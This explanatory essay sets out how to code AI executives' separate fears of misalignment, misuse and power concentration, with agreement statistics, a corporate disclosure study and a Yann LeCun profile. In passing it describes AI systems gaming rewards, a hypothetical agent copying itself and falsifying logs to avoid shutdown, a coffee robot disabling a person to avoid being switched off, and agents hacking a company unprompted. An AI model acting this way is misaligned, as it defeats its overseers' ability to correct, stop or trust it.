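# Coding which AI risks executives fear: misalignment, misuse and power concentration

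## Three different fears and the single scale that merges them

The heads of AI companies often speak publicly about the dangers of what they build, and outsiders listen closely because these executives decide which systems to train and how to release them. Journalists and researchers tend to reduce the statements to one measure of how worried an executive is, such as a probability of disaster, a label, or a position between unconcerned and alarmed. Any such measure is a single concern scale, and it combines at least three fears with different causes: that AI systems will escape human control (misalignment), that people will use AI to do great harm (misuse), and that a few people, companies or states will gain too much power through AI (power concentration).

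Two invented executives illustrate the problem with merging these fears into a single scale. Ruth expects AI systems to become smarter than the people who train them, and she doubts that anyone will get them to follow orders. Carl, who runs a rival company, expects them to follow orders perfectly, and he fears that whoever commands the best system could end up commanding everyone else. Both rate their concern at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when asked what governments should do, Ruth proposes a handful of well-guarded laboratories under close supervision, which is close to the concentration of power Carl fears.

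### Who or what does the harm

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Mild cases are common. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored more by circling, crashing and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. In that case the developers rewarded the wrong thing, but a system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

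The fear is that a far more capable system will make the same kind of error. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of cutting costs at its data centres. Engineers try to switch it off for an update. The agent cannot cut costs while it is off, so it copies itself elsewhere and falsifies the logs. In this case, the AI system itself causes harm that nobody intended.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, is the most severe form of this fear. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough. They found experts split between those who think such scenarios implausible and those who take human extinction seriously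 as an outcome. They also distinguish an active form, in which systems evade or disable oversight, from a passive one, in which people lose control by handing over too many decisions. For example, a finance ministry that lets AI systems draft its budgets and then choose among the drafts may eventually have no official who understands the accounts well enough to object, even though no system seized control. A coder can file both forms under misalignment, provided a note records whether the systems took control or people gave it away.

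In misuse, a person causes harm using an AI system that does what they ask. For example, a man with a grudge and some training in biology might get a chatbot to help him grow a pathogen by splitting the job into questions that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. By then, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in cyberattacks.

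Power concentration can cause harm even when the AI obeys its operators and no criminal uses it. Suppose one company's models come to run a country's payments, hospital records and tax office. Rivals cannot match the data it collects, ministers dare not quarrel with it, and its chief executive begins to tell them which laws he will accept. The harm comes from whoever holds the power, which could equally be a state with automated surveillance. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the feedback loop behind the corporate version, in which more data makes better models, better models attract more users, and more users supply more data. They add that past reform movements, such as the one against slavery, succeeded by shifting existing power, and that a regime with near-perfect surveillance might block the next one.

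Misuse and power concentration overlap. A general who stages a coup with AI-controlled drones misuses AI and gains unchecked power. But misuse is an act, while power concentration is a position someone holds, and many cases involve only one of them. For example, someone who uses AI to poison people gains no lasting power, and a monopolist may gain such power without ever breaking a law.

### What a number or a label leaves out

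The best-known single scale is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable. Grey and Segerie count as existential any outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential, such as direct extinction, permanent disempowerment by advanced systems, or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Suppose Ruth gives 18% to a takeover by AI systems that kills everyone, 1% to an engineered pandemic that does the same, and 1% to permanent dictatorship. Carl gives the same three outcomes 1%, 1% and 18%. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive, both have a p(doom) of 20% under this definition.

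If the question changes slightly to ask for the probability of human extinction, as surveys often do, Ruth's answer falls to 19%, while Carl's falls to 2% because people survive a dictatorship. Neither has changed their mind, but Carl, who seemed exactly as worried as Ruth, now seems hardly worried at all. Comparing two executives' published figures is therefore risky unless both answered the same question, with the same list of outcomes and the same time limit.

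P(doom) also leaves out harms short of doom. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. An executive who expects AI-written malware to cripple hospitals and power grids across a continent could honestly put p(doom) near zero.

Labels do worse, since they mix fears with policies. A "doomer" is ordinarily someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" is someone who wants it built faster and with fewer restraints. But one of the existential-risk researchers Hadshar interviewed used "AI doomers" for people who advocate very expensive policies, so for him the word described a camp as much as a belief. Neither label identifies a feared actor, meaning whoever the speaker expects to do the harm or hold the power. An executive may want to build AI as fast as possible because he fears that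 a hostile state will dominate the world if it gets there first. Calling him an "accelerationist" describes the policy he wants but obscures his fear of power concentration.

Public statements have the same gap. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed a statement that began, as Hadshar quotes it, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It mentions pandemics and nuclear war for comparison but includes no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Someone afraid of rogue systems and someone afraid of engineered viruses could both sign it, so a signature is decent evidence that a person takes some grave risk seriously but very little evidence of which one.

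### How three classifications divide the ground

Published classifications separate the fears, but they draw the lines differently, and the placement of power concentration varies most. The British government organised its 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park around two risks, misuse and loss of control. In the wording that Hadshar quotes, misuse covers AI helping a "bad actor" with biological attacks, cyberattacks or interference with critical systems, and loss of control covers advanced systems that people would want to align with their values. Carl's fear fits neither category, because his company or government may not be a "bad actor" in the summit's sense and his systems obey.

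The governments at that summit also commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside everyday unreliability such as invented facts, but cover passive loss of control partly in the chapter on systemic risks, under human autonomy. That chapter's other subject is the labour market, where they note that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital. Power concentration has no section of its own, though Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, lists it among AI's wider impacts in a foreword. The lack of a section may be partly because the 2026 edition was deliberately narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

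Grey and Segerie classify risks by cause, meaning who or what is mainly responsible: people who use AI as a tool (misuse), AI systems that behave unexpectedly (misalignment), or the interaction of AI with a complex society (systemic risk). They put power concentration under systemic risk, along with mass unemployment and the erosion of shared knowledge. They describe systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, which fits a slow drift towards monopoly but fits much less well when an executive believes that one particular rival is out to rule the world.

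| The fear | UK summit, 2023 | Bengio and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control | Loss of control | Malfunctions | Misalignment |
| People hand control over | No separate category | Partly under systemic risks | Systemic risks (enfeeblement) |
| People use AI to do harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| A few hold lasting, unchecked power | No category | No section of its own | Systemic risks |

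Each of these schemes suits its purpose. A government that plans safety tests, for example, has little use for a category on monopoly. Grey and Segerie concede that the categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, the work behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, in which many entries fit no single category. But anyone who sorts executives' statements with a borrowed scheme will miss the fears it leaves out. Someone using the summit's two categories would record no fears for Carl.

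### Why the fears come apart

A person can consistently hold any one of the three fears and reject the others, because they rest on different expectations. These are largely about whether advanced systems will do as people tell them and how many people will be able to give them orders. Ruth expects the systems to disobey, so who gives the orders hardly matters to her. If the systems obey and everyone has one, misuse is the natural worry, since a few of the hundreds of millions of users will want to kill. If they obey but very few people control them, Carl's worry is the natural one. An executive who is unsure what to expect may reasonably hold all three fears at once. Finding out whether people who hold one fear usually hold the others requires surveys.

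Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the same precautions do not work against every AI risk, and that success against misalignment may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. If they are right, separating these fears matters in practice. They discuss AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as a system better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. They assume that it pursues goals and is powerful enough to dominate humanity.

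Suppose a very powerful AI system has goals its designers did not intend. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, it has a reason to gather power and resources, which help with almost any goal, and to remove people who might interfere. One objection is that a moderate amount of power usually suffices. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that more is nearly always better for an open-ended goal, and that a vastly superior system would lose little by taking it. If the system instead does what its operators want, operators with bad aims can use it to overpower everyone else. This second danger depends on alignment working, because operators can't carry out a plan of many steps with a system that doesn't do what they want.

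They do not present this as logically unavoidable. A system is always aligned with someone, and if it were aligned with every being whose interests count, there would be no outsiders left to exploit. Alignment can also be partial, or it can be static, so that the system keeps the goals its makers had when they trained it even if they later change their minds, which makes it harder to repurpose. The practical techniques, however, can also serve harmful ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer; in constitutional AI, another model does the rating; in representation engineering, developers alter the patterns inside the network to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. Each of these techniques can also be used to produce the opposite behaviour, and a small amount of further training can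 cheaply undo earlier safety training. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

The argument seems weakest for the lone attacker. The training that makes a model helpful usually also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grant that this offsets some of the risk. They reply that a model with no helpfulness training would be much less dangerous to begin with, which is plausible, but they have little direct evidence for it. The two 2024 red-team studies they cite found no significant difference between the biological attack plans of people with a language model and those of people with only the internet. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of alignment training. Later company tests, which they also cite, did find models becoming more useful for such work, but this may only reflect greater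 capability.

The argument is much stronger when applied to the people who own the system. Designers can train refusals away, and a government can coerce the designers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the result misuse, but a small group ruling everyone else through an obedient AGI is a clear case of power concentration. If it is coded that way, the conflict they describe is mainly between Ruth's fear and Carl's, and the would-be poisoner matters less.

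In principle, an AGI whose goals included resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be superhuman. But customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask, and many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them from outside. People who can correct a system can also redirect it. All of this depends on strong assumptions about machines that did not exist when Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They do not conclude that companies should stop work on alignment, and they name measures that should reduce both dangers, including less racing between companies and states, outside risk assessments before release, and clear liability for harm. An executive's support for those measures therefore reveals little about which danger they have in mind.

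Companies already face a more revealing choice, between open and restricted release. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Bengio and colleagues explain that publishing the weights lets researchers and small firms study the model and adapt it, for instance to languages that large companies neglect, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They add that it also lets attackers strip out the safeguards and work unmonitored, and that the developer can never recall the copies. If the company keeps the weights and sells access instead, it can watch for abuse, fix faults and cut off a customer. But it can cut off any customer on its own terms. Grey and Segerie warn of this dependence when they imagine a society that needs AI systems to function and rents them from a handful of corporations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung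 similarly argue that open weights give more people the chance to do harm, while restricting them risks massive power concentration.

It is less clear how much open release spreads power. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few providers own most of the computing capacity. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A firm that downloads such a model can use it independently but doesn't gain the ability to build the next one, which the original developer can keep closed. Some of the misuse that open release enables may also be avoidable. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model loses some useful knowledge.

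Suppose a legislature proposes to ban publishing the weights of the most capable models. Ruth and Carl both still rate their concern at 8, but Ruth supports the bill because a published model can't be recalled, while Carl opposes it because it may be impossible to take power back from companies that keep their models' weights private.

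## How to code each fear separately

Ruth and Carl are easy to tell apart because they are invented. In long interviews, real executives move between dangers, joke about some and forget to mention others. Recording each fear separately requires a codebook, a set of written rules for converting statements into categories and scores. The rules should be precise enough that two coders working independently would give nearly the same answers.

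### From a transcript to a record

The coder first chooses a period and lists every text from it in which the executive speaks or writes in their own name, such as essays, testimony, interviews and posts. The coder should make this list before reading anything, because someone who already thinks of an executive as a doomer will tend to remember the interviews that fit. Full transcripts are better than press quotations, which often keep the alarming sentence and drop the qualification after it. Company policies belong in a separate file, since lawyers and committees usually help write them.

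The next step is to divide each text into statements. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) coded the annual 10-K filings of American listed companies sentence by sentence, using neighbouring sentences for context where needed. That suits a legal filing, but people often take several sentences to make one point when they speak, so for executives the better unit is a run of sentences that makes a single point. A comparison ("this worries me more than that") should stay whole, because each half helps to show how serious the speaker thinks the other is. One person should divide all the texts before anyone assigns codes. Otherwise two coders may seem to disagree about a fear when they have only divided the text differently.

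Searching for keywords is a poor substitute for reading because it can miss fears expressed in everyday language. For example, a search would probably miss "I don't want one guy in California running the world," which expresses a fear of power concentration.

The coder then marks every risk that a statement mentions, even if it mentions all three. Risks outside the three, such as biased hiring software, are marked "other", and vague remarks like "this could go very badly" are marked "unspecified". *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with vagueness in a database of published risk descriptions. The researchers tried to code what causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and when the risk arises, and succeeded for 1,480 of 1,725 entries. Another 136 contained too little information, and some were too broad to code, such as "damage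 to political and economic institutions". Despite the grave wording of the 2023 extinction statement, a signature on it is also marked "unspecified".

Each risk that the coder marks gets a level, which is how grave the speaker says it is.

| Level | Meaning | Invented remark about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dismissed | "Nobody is going to build a plague with a chatbot." |
| 1 | Minor or remote | "There'll be some scams, and we'll deal with them." |
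| 2 | Serious | "Criminals will do real damage with these models unless we act." |
| 3 | Among the gravest | "An engineered pandemic is what keeps me up at night." |
| Missing | Not addressed | (The speaker never brings it up.) |

How grave a fear is differs from how clearly it is stated. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which analyses companies' annual reports, also grades risks from 1 to 3, but for how explicit the passage is. By that measure, 41.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned some AI risk and 30.3% did so explicitly. The remark about scams would probably get the top grade for explicitness because it is unmistakable, but its gravity level is only 1.

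Each level combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, because speakers usually combine the two. An executive who says an AI takeover would end civilisation, but puts the chance at one in a billion, gets a 1. An executive who puts the chance at 10% and says this risk is the reason he founded his company gets a 3. The coder scores only what speakers assert for themselves, so "some of my colleagues think it will kill us all" gets no level unless the speaker agrees.

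For each risk, the coder also records the feared actor, the time horizon and the proposed remedy. Recording the actor helps distinguish between two executives who both give power concentration a 3, one because of a foreign government and the other because of a competitor. The time horizon should be the speaker's own ("within five years") or "none given". The coder quotes remedies first and categorizes them later, if at all, because support for a measure often reveals little about the fear behind it. The coder also needs to record the date the executive spoke, which may be months before publication, and the audience, because people may describe the same danger differently to senators and to shareholders.

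A risk is coded as missing if the speaker never mentions it, and as 0 only if he dismisses it. Suppose an executive gives four interviews. In one, the interviewer asks about concentrated power and he calls it the gravest danger, which scores a 3. Nobody raises it in the other three. If silence counts as 0, his average is 0.75, which makes him look nearly dismissive of the risk he fears most. If silence counts as missing, his score is 3, and his record should show both that score and that it comes from one interview.

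An executive who writes 20,000 words on the dangers of AI without mentioning his own company's power has arguably chosen to leave it out. But the text alone doesn't show whether he finds the subject trivial, embarrassing or off topic, so scoring the omission as 0 would mean guessing at his reasons.

### Level and share of attention

How often a speaker brings up a risk is a separate measurement, called share of attention. It is the fraction of the speaker's risk statements that concern that risk. The shares add up to 1 because a statement that mentions two risks counts half towards each, and "other" and "unspecified" have their own shares.

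Suppose Nadia and Tomas each make 20 risk statements in a year, of which 10 concern misuse, 6 misalignment and 4 power concentration. Both have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Nadia sells chatbots to banks. Her customers keep asking about fraud, so she keeps talking about it, mostly to say that her filters catch it. She calls rogue AI a fairy tale and expects competition to keep monopolies in check. Her levels are 1 for misuse, 0 for misalignment and 1 for power concentration. Journalists keep asking Tomas about fraud, so he talks about it a lot too. He thinks criminals will do serious damage that society can survive, but he expects AI systems to slip out of human control, and permanent dictatorship frightens him just as much. His levels are 2 for misuse, 3 for misalignment and 3 for power concentration. Misuse is the least of Tomas's three fears, and Nadia isn't very afraid of any of them,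 but coding by the share of their comments about each risk would make misuse the top fear for both.

Coders should still record share of attention, because counting mentions takes less judgement than grading them. If a share rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in a year, something has changed, but it may only be what interviewers ask, so coders should note who raised the subject. A dismissal also counts as a risk statement, so an executive who ridicules the idea of an AI takeover in every interview will have a large share for misalignment and a level of 0.

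A long text often contains several statements about one risk at different levels. It is better to give the text the highest level that the speaker doesn't take back later in it than to average the levels, because an average would understate the fear of someone who explains it gravely once and then mentions it ten times in passing. One rhetorical flourish can still set the level for a whole interview, so the coder also keeps the scores for the individual statements. The executive's risk profile then lists each text's level for each of the three risks, with dates and sources.

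### Hard cases

Suppose an executive fears that a president will use AI to rig an election, track down his opponents and stay in office for life. The coder marks both misuse and power concentration. If the president gained the same power lawfully, say because his ministries controlled the only AI system that could run the economy, the coder would mark only power concentration. If AI systems seized power for themselves, the coder would mark misalignment instead, since no person, company or state would end up in charge.

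A fear that people will gradually hand their decisions to AI goes under misalignment, as passive loss of control, only if the speaker thinks people could no longer take the decisions back. The AI Risk Repository has a broader category, loss of human agency. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of large companies' public documents, used that category for a warning from the software company Salesforce that its AI might send emails a sales manager had not approved. The manager can switch the tool off, so here the warning goes under "other".

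The code for a fear of model theft depends on what the speaker expects the thief to do. Fear that a gang will steal a model to write malware is coded as misuse, and fear that a state will steal one to gain a permanent lead over its neighbours is coded as power concentration. If the speaker only minds losing the property, the code is "other". Meta's annual report, which Saeri and colleagues quote, falls under this code because it lists model weights among the "valuable intellectual property" at risk. Fear that a model will copy itself to an outside server is coded as misalignment, since nobody has stolen the model.

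Job loss alone is not one of the three fears, because mass unemployment could happen with obedient AI systems, law-abiding users and dozens of competing companies. But if a speaker argues that people without jobs can't strike, so whoever owns the machines no longer has to listen to them, the coder should mark that argument as power concentration.

Remarks about a model's capabilities can also mislead coders. The Repository's dangerous capabilities category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Saeri and colleagues used it for a passage in Google's safety framework about a model that can acquire resources and run extra copies of itself. The passage describes the risks such a model could pose "if misused", so the feared actor is a person and the code is misuse, even though the capabilities sound like rogue AI. If the speaker names no actor and the context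 doesn't make one clear, the coder marks "unspecified".

### One statement in full

On 3 March 2026 Helen, the invented head of an AI company, tells a parliamentary committee:

> People ask me whether the machines will turn on us, but that's a film plot. I'm afraid of a general who steals our model and no longer needs soldiers who might refuse his orders. That could happen within five years, so we should guard these models the way we guard warheads.

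This is one statement, because Helen is making a comparison.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Feared actor | AI system | State | State |
| Time horizon | None given | Within five years | Within five years |
| Proposed remedy | None | Guard models "the way we guard warheads" | Guard models "the way we guard warheads" |
| Counts towards share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

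The date is 3 March 2026 and the audience is legislators. The theft gets no separate code because Helen explains what the thief would do. A general who plots against his own government doesn't fit "state" neatly, but he commands the state's army, and no other actor on the list fits better.

A second coder might reject the 3 for power concentration because Helen never says that the general would stay in power. The first coder could answer that soldiers who refuse orders are one of the main checks on a general, and that Helen describes him escaping that check. Both readings are reasonable, and the codebook's users need to know how often coders disagree in this way.

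### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders read the same 100 passages and decide whether each one mentions misuse. Both say yes to 30 and both say no to 50. Of the other 20, each coder says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the passages, but two people who were guessing would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

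Each coder said yes to 40% of the passages and no to 60%. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have said yes 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and no 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses these bands but describes them as arbitrary.

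Correcting for chance agreement can change which category looks most reliable. In their study of 10-K reports, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agreed on 95.5% of sentences for reputational risks and 93% for societal risks, yet kappa was lower for reputational risks (0.75 against 0.82). Chance agreement is higher when coders give nearly every sentence the same answer, and these figures imply that it was about 82% for reputational risks and 61% for societal ones.

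If executives seldom mention power concentration, kappa can be low even when the coders agree on most passages. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, both coders find this fear in 1, neither finds it in 95, and each finds it in 2 where the other doesn't. They agree on 96% of the passages, but kappa is only about 0.31. *Clinical Scores in Veterinary Medicine* describes this as one of the kappa paradoxes, in which kappa can be close to 0 despite high raw agreement. It is best to publish the raw counts next to kappa and to test the coders on a sample with many passages about the rare fear.

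Kappa in this form measures agreement on one yes-or-no question at a time. When a passage can have several labels, Jaccard similarity compares the two coders' full sets of labels. It is the number of labels that both coders chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder marks Helen's statement as misalignment, misuse and power concentration, and the other marks only misalignment and misuse, the similarity is 2/3. Averaging the similarity over all passages gives a single figure.

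Unlike kappa, Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance agreement, which depends on the number of labels. Two coders who each picked one label at random would average 0.33 with three labels but only about 0.04 with 24, so a score of 0.5 is much stronger evidence of real agreement with the longer list. Coders also have to agree in advance how to score passages that neither of them labels, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

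Levels require a different measure because they have an order. Two coders who give a 3 and a 2 disagree much less than two who give a 3 and a 0, but ordinary kappa treats both disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha weights each disagreement by its size, and it works with any number of coders and with missing data. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* compares alpha with a version of kappa for several coders. It recommends either measure when the categories have no order and no values are missing, and only alpha otherwise. In its case study, treating ordered categories as unordered made the coders look considerably less reliable than they were.

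That advice assumes that the gaps are random, as when a coder falls ill and skips some interviews. An executive's silence isn't random, so coders should first use kappa to test whether they agree that a statement mentions a risk, and then use alpha to test whether they agree on the levels of the statements that they agree mention one. Alpha also doesn't separate random error from systematic bias, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. A coder who scores everyone one level too high needs a different correction from one who is careless, and comparing the coders' average levels will usually show which problem a coder has.

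### What 200 companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a large study of this kind in October 2026. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, made up of each company's annual report and any other official documents they could find on AI risks or AI governance. They coded these for the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it made a public statement that "recognizes the existence or relevance" of that risk, whether or not it described a response.

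A search for 165 terms found 7,085 passages. A language model, GPT-5.2, judged which, if any, of the 24 AI risks each passage acknowledged and supplied a quotation as evidence. A human reviewer then weighed the evidence for each company and risk and made the final decision.

To check the model, Saeri and colleagues had people independently code a sample of 500 passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans and from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human. Mean Jaccard similarity for which risks it acknowledged ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 between humans and from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, or better, which is a good reason to use it for the first reading of thousands of passages. This agreement doesn't prove that the model was right,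 because a model and a person can make the same mistake.

Human coders reached a low kappa of 0.43 on a yes-or-no question about corporate documents, and grading the gravity of an executive's spoken remark from 0 to 3 is probably harder. Coding remedies may be harder still. Saeri and colleagues also tried to classify the measures that companies take against AI risks, but agreement between humans on the specific measure was only 0.24 to 0.42. They attributed this to draft categories and thin descriptions, and reported only whether a company mentioned any measure.

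Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies acknowledged the Repository's nearest equivalents to the three fears at very different rates. The last column of the table covers companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as Google and Meta.

| Risk in the Repository | Nearest fear | Largest 100 companies | The 13 general-purpose developers among them |
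|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None of the three | 41 | 11 (85%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 35 | 8 (62%) |
| Loss of human agency | Misalignment (control given away) | 4 | 2 (15%) |
| AI misalignment | Misalignment | 2 | 2 (15%) |
| Power centralization | Power concentration | 0 | 0 |

None of the other 100 companies acknowledged power centralization either, although a companion survey of experts placed it among the most severe risks. The study's yes-or-no coding can't distinguish silence from dismissal, since a company that publicly ridiculed the idea would be coded the same way as one that never mentioned it. Companies are also unlikely to warn in an annual report that they may become too powerful.

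The percentages for developers are based on 13 companies, so a single company moves them by almost 8 points. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks also combines very different worries. PepsiCo is included because its annual report warns that AI may help hackers attack PepsiCo. Google is included because its safety framework covers the possibility that a Google model could carry out cyberattacks on its own. Both companies count as acknowledging the same risk, though only Google's document concerns harm done with the company's own technology. Coding levels and feared actors would have separated the two companies.

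The study provides limited evidence about executives. It codes companies, and a passage that a legal department approved may reflect little of what the chief executive fears. It excludes transcripts of interviews and speeches unless the company published them as its official position, so it misses most occasions when executives speak for themselves. Because the sample contains only listed companies, it also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives are among the most quoted people on the subject. A codebook for executives has to start with the interviews that Saeri and colleagues excluded.

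### Stated fears and held fears

Even a perfectly reliable coder would measure only what people say. Saeri and colleagues call disclosure an "imperfect proxy" for what a company recognises, because a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it without doing anything about it. Executives, too, may stay silent about a risk they fear or warn of one they don't. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and warning about a foreign rival may help to win subsidies. A lawyer may advise a chief executive never to discuss monopoly. A level of 3 is therefore evidence of a fear but doesn't prove it, even though any particular warning may be sincere.

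A statement is better evidence of fear if it could cost the speaker money. For example, an executive who tells investors that the next model may be too dangerous to sell is probably not just doing marketing. A fear is also more believable if an executive describes it the same way to legislators, investors and staff than if he mentions it only to legislators, though a rehearsed message can be consistent too.

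Suppose that a month after her testimony to the committee, Helen tells investors that the risk of a general misusing a stolen model is small and that her company has it under control. The coder records two dated scores for misuse, a 3 for the testimony and a 1 for the remarks to investors. The coder doesn't average them, because the result would be 2, a level Helen never expressed.

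## Yann LeCun: rogue AI dismissed, control by a few companies feared

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He joined Facebook in 2013 to set up its AI research lab and was chief AI scientist at Meta, its parent company, when the public argument about AI risk intensified in 2023. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he left in late 2025 to build Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a Paris startup that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. He is its executive chairman.

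LeCun dismisses the risk of rogue AI, but he has warned since at least 2023 that control of AI by a few companies would be a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio both became known for their warnings, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who "is not deeply concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence". That description fits his view of rogue AI but not his view of control by a few companies.

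### Why he dismisses rogue AI

LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That October he told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein would have been rich and powerful (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). On this view, evolution gave people their drive for power, and a machine would have such a drive only if an engineer built it in.

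He also thinks that today's leading systems, large language models (LLMs), are too limited to take over anything. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. In a conference conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic in July 2025, while still at Meta, LeCun said that they lack four abilities that intelligence requires: understanding the physical world, remembering over long periods, reasoning and planning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) includes a transcript. An LLM uses the same amount of computation for each word, however hard the question. It also learns mostly from text, although a four-year-old has taken in as much information through sight as the largest models have from all the public text on the internet. He proposes training systems on video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel.

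AMI Labs is built on that alternative, so LeCun now profits if investors believe that LLMs fall short. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. His own claims about LLMs warrant the same suspicion, though he was making them before he had a company to promote.

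Even if he is right about LLMs, that only delays the risk. In 2023 he conceded that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, and in 2025 he thought it might happen within a decade. AI systems can also do harm long before they match people at everything. Forlini reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Software can break into a company without the physical skills of a domestic robot, which LeCun likes to point out nobody has yet.

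His case therefore depends mostly on a third claim, that engineers can build advanced systems to be safe. He calls his design objective-driven AI. The system is given an objective and a set of guardrails, and it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the objective without breaking them. For example, a kitchen robot that had to make dinner quickly but never swing a knife near a person would reject any plan that broke the rule, however much time the plan saved. An LLM has no such mechanism, because its only objective is whatever the user types, and how it interprets that depends on its training. In the slides for a talk, LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

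In February 2026 LeCun went further and called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" in a reply to Bengio, reproduced on a blog, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Bengio had proposed AI that makes predictions but has no goals, since goals might give it dangerous drives. LeCun recommended AI with goals instead. He thinks LLMs are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text.

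### The robot that fetches coffee

The main objection to LeCun is the instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that a system can seek control without wishing to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this objection to him in a public online exchange in 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person.

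Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance that the person switches the robot off is *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button first, its score is 1. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the example, the designers could subtract *c* points for disabling a person. Pressing the button would then earn 1 − *c*, so the robot would press it only if *c* were smaller than *p*. Because *p* is a probability and can't exceed 1, the robot would never press the button if the penalty were above 1 point.

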